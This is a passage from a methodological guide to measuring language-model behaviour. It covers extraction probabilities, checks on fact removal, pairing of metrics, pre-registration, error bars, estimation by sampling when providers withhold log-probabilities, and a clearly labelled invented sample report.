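Greedy decoding reproduces A but not B, although a random sample is 47 times as likely to reproduce B. In random sampling, small chances of picking a different token add up over the 50 tokens of A. They don't affect greedy decoding, because each correct token is still the most probable. Greedy decoding fails on B because one correct token is slightly less probable than another token.

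The right metric depends on how people will use the model. If a program always decodes greedily, it will produce passage A and not passage B. If it samples at temperature 1, passage B is the greater risk. Other temperatures can change which passage is more likely. For example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, which squares each probability before the softmax rescales them. Suppose that at every position, one other token has all the probability not already specified. The chance of reproducing A then rises from 0.5% to 54%, while the chance for B rises only from 24% to 38%. Reports of sampling probabilities should therefore include the temperature and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

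*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied the probabilistic measure to books and found that most of the models it tested had not memorised most of the books. It counts a passage as extractable if its probability reaches a chosen minimum, which turns the probability into a threshold metric again. At temperature 1, both passages above would count with a minimum of 0.1%, only B would with a minimum of 1%, and neither would with a minimum of 30%. Plotting the number of extractable passages against the minimum would show readers how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

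#### What counts as removed?

The best way to check whether a fact has been removed from a model is to compare the altered model with a similar one trained without the fact. The second model still assigns the right answer some probability, so the target is that probability rather than zero. If it assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.02 and the altered model assigns 0.45, the removal is clearly incomplete. If the altered model assigns 0.0000001, the developer may have trained it to avoid the word instead of removing the fact. Log-probability shows a large difference between 0.0000001 and 0.02, but on the probability scale both are close to 0.

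An average can hide a private fact that a model is certain to reveal. If the mean probability over 100 private facts is 0.01, each fact may have a probability of 0.01, or one may have a probability of 1 and the others 0. The highest probabilities should therefore be reported separately, and the test should include other wordings of the question and the answer.

A developer also needs to know whether the removal damaged anything else. As with compression, this requires measuring gains and losses in accuracy, the share of changed answers, and KL divergence from the original model, here on prompts unrelated to the removed material.

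## What to compute and report

A researcher should write down the exact claim being tested before choosing a metric. For example, "The model knows where the Eiffel Tower is" could mean that the model will write "Paris", that it gives "Paris" more probability than "Rome", or that it gives "Paris" more probability than an older version did. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own metric.

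### From claim to metric

| Claim | Main metric | Check | Reason for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model will write X | Probability of X at the settings people use, or the share of samples that give X if the model reasons first | A reading of the written answers | The first token can point to a different answer from the one the model writes |
| The model has partly learned X | Log-probability of the right answer, per token | Logit difference from a close foil, compared with guessing | Log-probability registers small gains, but it also rises when a model merely learns the format |
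| This component contributes to X | Logit difference | Log-probabilities of answer and foil separately, then accuracy with all the components patched together | Probability can miss harmful components, and damage can look like recovery |
| This circuit reproduces the model | Average absolute gap in logit difference | Share of the model's answers reproduced, with right and wrong ones counted separately | Averages can hide mismatches, and circuits often miss the model's errors |
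| These models differ at X | Difference in accuracy on the same prompts | Difference in log-probability, or in bits per byte if the tokenizers differ | A more accurate model can have worse log-probability if it is overconfident |

A second metric is a useful check only if it fails in different situations from the main metric. Accuracy among the listed choices and the correct choice's share of the choices' total probability make a poor pair, because neither measures how much probability the model gives to the rest of the vocabulary.

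The right main metric for the first row also depends on how people run the model. It is accuracy over the whole vocabulary if the program always writes the top token, and mean probability if the program samples.

One-token metrics are risky partly because they are convenient. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which could mean reading a hundred full answers to check a claim about what a model will write.

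### Reporting norms

Official guidance on testing language models is recent and general. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft in early 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the international guide builds on that draft. More specific advice comes from research papers. These norms have published backing:

- Describe the procedure exactly. Miller and colleagues recommend this for circuits, having found that small changes of method moved one circuit's score a long way.
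- Check the answer's score and the foil's score separately, and include at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. Both recommendations come from Heimersheim and Nanda.
- Show the spread over prompts. Miller and colleagues want the worst case as well as the average. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score.
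- Give a baseline, so that readers can tell whether 10% is a good score. For circuits, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present software that runs six kinds of check, with matched baselines, instead of giving one faithfulness score.
- Release the result for every question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, asks this of leaderboards, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can work out the error bars for any pair of models.

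The next norms are inferences from documented cases:

- Write out the formula with its order of averaging. The John-and-Mary circuit scored much higher when Miller and colleagues averaged percentages instead of dividing one average by another.
- List the answer strings and the foils, including any leading space. In *Mind the Gap*, that space decided which of two models led on MMLU.
- Report a threshold metric from the same outputs as the continuous one. Xu found two models far apart in accuracy but almost equal in logit difference.
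- Mark the level of guessing for each metric. Du and colleagues showed that a Brier score can improve up to that level without any gain in knowledge.
- Say how many training seeds the result covers, and plot each one. Zhao and colleagues found that runs differing only in the seed could split into successes and failures.
- State the numerical precision. Yang and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic can change which edges end up in a circuit.
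- Store log-probabilities for each prompt as well as finished scores, so that others can apply a different metric.

Heimersheim and Nanda keep patching results in one large table, with a row per experiment and a column per metric. A comparison of models could use one row for each pair of model and prompt. Each row should hold the log-probability of each answer token and each foil, the answer's rank, and the top token with its log-probability. Anyone can then recalculate all five metrics, average them in either order, or drop a faulty prompt.

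Storage is rarely an obstacle. Ten numbers for each of 1,000 prompts take about 40 kilobytes. A full distribution over a 100,000-token vocabulary for each prompt would take 400 megabytes, but only metrics such as KL divergence and total variation require it.

### Choosing the metric before seeing the results

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to justify their metrics. If they change the procedure later, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For a per-token study, it may be enough to write two lines in advance, one naming the main metric and its foil and the other naming the check. A researcher who later finds a better foil can use it, but should also report the result with the old one.

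Without such a record, readers can't tell how many metrics the researcher tried. Suppose two models are equally good and a researcher tests five independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Metrics calculated from the same logits are far from independent, so the real figure should be lower, though usually still above 5%. Testing each of the five at the 1% level would keep the overall chance at or below 5%, but is probably too strict for metrics so closely related.

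A simpler approach is to test the claim with one metric chosen in advance and report the others without testing them. Researchers can still follow Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to compute many metrics. They can explore with all of them on half of the prompts, then test the claim with one metric on the other half.

Reporting many metrics also makes a paper harder to read. In a table with twelve columns, almost any model is best on some metric, and the column that supports the claim is hard to find. The main metric and the check belong in the main text, and the other metrics belong in an appendix.

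### When two metrics disagree

If the main metric and the check lead to different conclusions, the researcher should report both results, find the prompts or tokens that cause the disagreement, and narrow the claim to what the results support.

Researchers should first sort the prompts by how much each one adds to the difference between the models. If a handful account for most of it, the disagreement comes from averaging, and someone should read those prompts. Researchers can remove prompts with typing errors if they report doing so, but they should keep real failures.

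If most prompts show the same disagreement, other tokens are the likely cause. The log-probability of the answer splits into two parts:

ln p(answer) = ln [p(answer) / (p(answer) + p(foil))] + ln [p(answer) + p(foil)]

The first part depends only on the logit difference. The second shows how likely the model is to give either of the two answers. Take the two invented models from the Eiffel Tower reversal, where model A gives "Paris" 0.30 and "Rome" 0.03, and model B gives them 0.40 and 0.20:

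| | Choice between the cities | Either city | Log-probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.095 | −1.109 | −1.204 |
| Model B | −0.405 | −0.511 | −0.916 |
| B minus A | −0.310 | +0.598 | +0.288 |

All of B's lead comes from the second column. The claim "B is better at locating the Eiffel Tower" should therefore be replaced with "B is more likely to write 'Paris' next, although it separates Paris from Rome less clearly". The two parts still add up to the total after averaging over many prompts, so the same table can be used for a whole test set.

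If you can't find out why two metrics disagree, the claim should include the metric, as in "B is better by log-probability but not by accuracy". Reporting only a favourite metric would hide the disagreement.

### Error bars

A score is uncertain for two reasons. The prompts are only some of those that the researcher could have used, and a model that samples its answers may answer the same prompt differently next time. Evan Miller writes the variance of an average score over n independent prompts as

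variance = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. If the model answers in one token, reading the right token's probability removes the second term, because that probability is already the average over all possible samples. In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6:

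| Score for each prompt | Variance per prompt | Prompts needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer, right or wrong | 1/4 | 2,500 |
| Average of four sampled answers | 1/8 | 1,250 |
| Exact probability of the right token | 1/12 | 833 |

Using token probabilities cuts the variance by two thirds here, but the reduction depends on the model. If the right token has a probability of 0.95 on half of the prompts and 0.05 on the rest, the reduction is only 19%, because sampled answers to the same prompt hardly vary. The method doesn't work for models that reason before they answer, for which Miller recommends averaging several samples per prompt.

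Lowering the temperature is not a substitute. At temperature 0, the model gives the same answer every time, but each prompt's score becomes 0 or 1. In a true/false version of the example, this triples the variance between prompts, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average. If the probabilities of the correct answer are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Mean probability and top-token accuracy are different quantities, so an error bar for one can't be used for the other.

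#### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same prompts, the researcher should calculate the difference between their scores on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. The same prompts tend to be hard for both models, and pairing the scores in this way cancels out that shared difficulty. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems. Without pairing, two models near 50% accuracy have to be about 11 points apart to differ significantly at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

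Wang also offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. For a model with 60% accuracy on 1,000 prompts, that is 1.5 percentage points, so a lead of less than 3 points could easily be chance. Wang's data covers only right-or-wrong scores, so the rule may fail for log-probability or logit difference.

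To plan a test, Miller's formula for the number of prompts can be simplified to

n = 7.8 × variance of the paired differences / (smallest difference of interest)²

With a variance of 1/9, about 970 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points.

#### Where the usual formula fails

The formula assumes that prompts are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Tests of narrow behaviours are especially prone to this problem because researchers often generate them from templates. The John-and-Mary prompts come from 15 sentence templates, so 10,000 of them may carry much less information than 10,000 independent prompts would. Treating each template as a cluster is safer, although 15 clusters are few for this correction.

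The formula also fails on small test sets. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it usually gives error bars that are much too small when there are fewer than a few hundred prompts. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is 0, as though the model could never fail. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely gives a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%.

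The researcher first has to decide whether the claim is about the prompts tested or about all prompts like them. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls accuracy on the tested prompts benchmark accuracy and accuracy on all similar prompts generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With exact token probabilities and a fixed list of prompts, benchmark accuracy has rounding error but no sampling error. A claim about a narrow behaviour nearly always extends to new prompts, so it needs the wider error bars of generalized accuracy.

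Under the checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers should state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist also warns against symmetric bars that extend into impossible values, which can easily happen with probabilities near 0 or 1.

### When the provider hides the log-probabilities

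Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read every logit. For the leading commercial models, access has shrunk.

- OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, doesn't support log-probabilities or a custom temperature. Users can't switch its reasoning off either. Earlier models were more open. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, though requests for several alternative tokens often failed.
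- Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. They later stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro, according to users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. When J_Kvt asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a reply on Google's forum described the change as intended for all 3.X models. The thread doesn't cover Gemini 4.
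- Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists log-probabilities as ignored in requests and always empty in responses.

The alternative is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. Suppose n samples include a copies of the right answer and b copies of the foil:

| Quantity | Estimate | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | a / n | Standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n) |
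| Log-probability | ln(a / n) | Impossible if a is 0, and imprecise for rare answers |
| Log of the ratio between answer and foil | ln(a / b) | Standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b), and both answers have to appear |
| Rank | Order of the counts | Works only for common answers |

If 1,000 samples include 900 of "Paris" and 20 of "Rome", the log of the ratio is 3.8 with a standard error of 0.23. Estimating a probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes 100 samples for an answer with probability 0.5, but 9,900 for a rare answer with probability 0.01. Estimating KL divergence over a whole vocabulary from samples is therefore impractical.

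Providers' settings restrict sampling too. Anthropic returns one answer per request, and its newer models don't allow a temperature below 1. They also fix top_p at 0.99, which normally limits each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 99% of the probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5% may never appear. If an answer never appeared in ten thousand samples, we could normally conclude that its probability is below about 0.03%, but under this setting we can conclude only that users are unlikely to see it.

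Sampling works almost as well as token probabilities for testing whether a model will write X, and it measures the model as people use it, including its reasoning. It is a poor substitute for testing whether a model has partly learned X, because the relevant probabilities are often too small for X to appear in the samples. Claims about components and circuits require access to the weights either way.

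### A sample report

The report below is invented, including its models, prompts and numbers. It compares models A and B, which share a tokenizer, on completing "X is in the city of".

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim and metrics, fixed in advance | B writes the right city next more often than A. Main metric: accuracy over the whole vocabulary. Check: logit difference. |
| Prompts | 600 landmarks in two wordings each, 1,200 prompts in all. Standard errors treat each landmark as a cluster. |
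| Answers and foils | One-token city names with a leading space. Each city serves equally often as answer and as foil. |
| Accuracy | A 71.0%, B 76.0%. Difference +5.0 points, standard error 1.6, 95% interval +1.9 to +8.1. B gained 150 prompts and lost 90. |
| Baselines | Always answering "Paris" scores 4.0%. Guessing between answer and foil gives an average logit difference of 0. |
| Logit difference, averaged over prompts | A 3.9, B 3.6. Difference −0.3, 95% interval −0.5 to −0.1. |
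| Mean log-probability, answer and foil | A −0.95 and −4.85, B −0.73 and −4.33. |
| Disagreement | B leads in accuracy and A in logit difference. On 138 of the 150 prompts that B gained, A's top token was "the". |
| Spread | +6.0 points in the first wording, +4.0 in the second. One training seed per model, so the result says nothing about the training methods. |
| Precision and data | 16-bit weights, 32-bit log-probabilities, temperature 1. A file gives the log-probabilities of answer, foil and top token, and the answer's rank, for every prompt. |
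| Narrowed claim | B writes the right city next more often, mainly because it is more likely to name a city. It does not separate the right city from the foil more clearly. |
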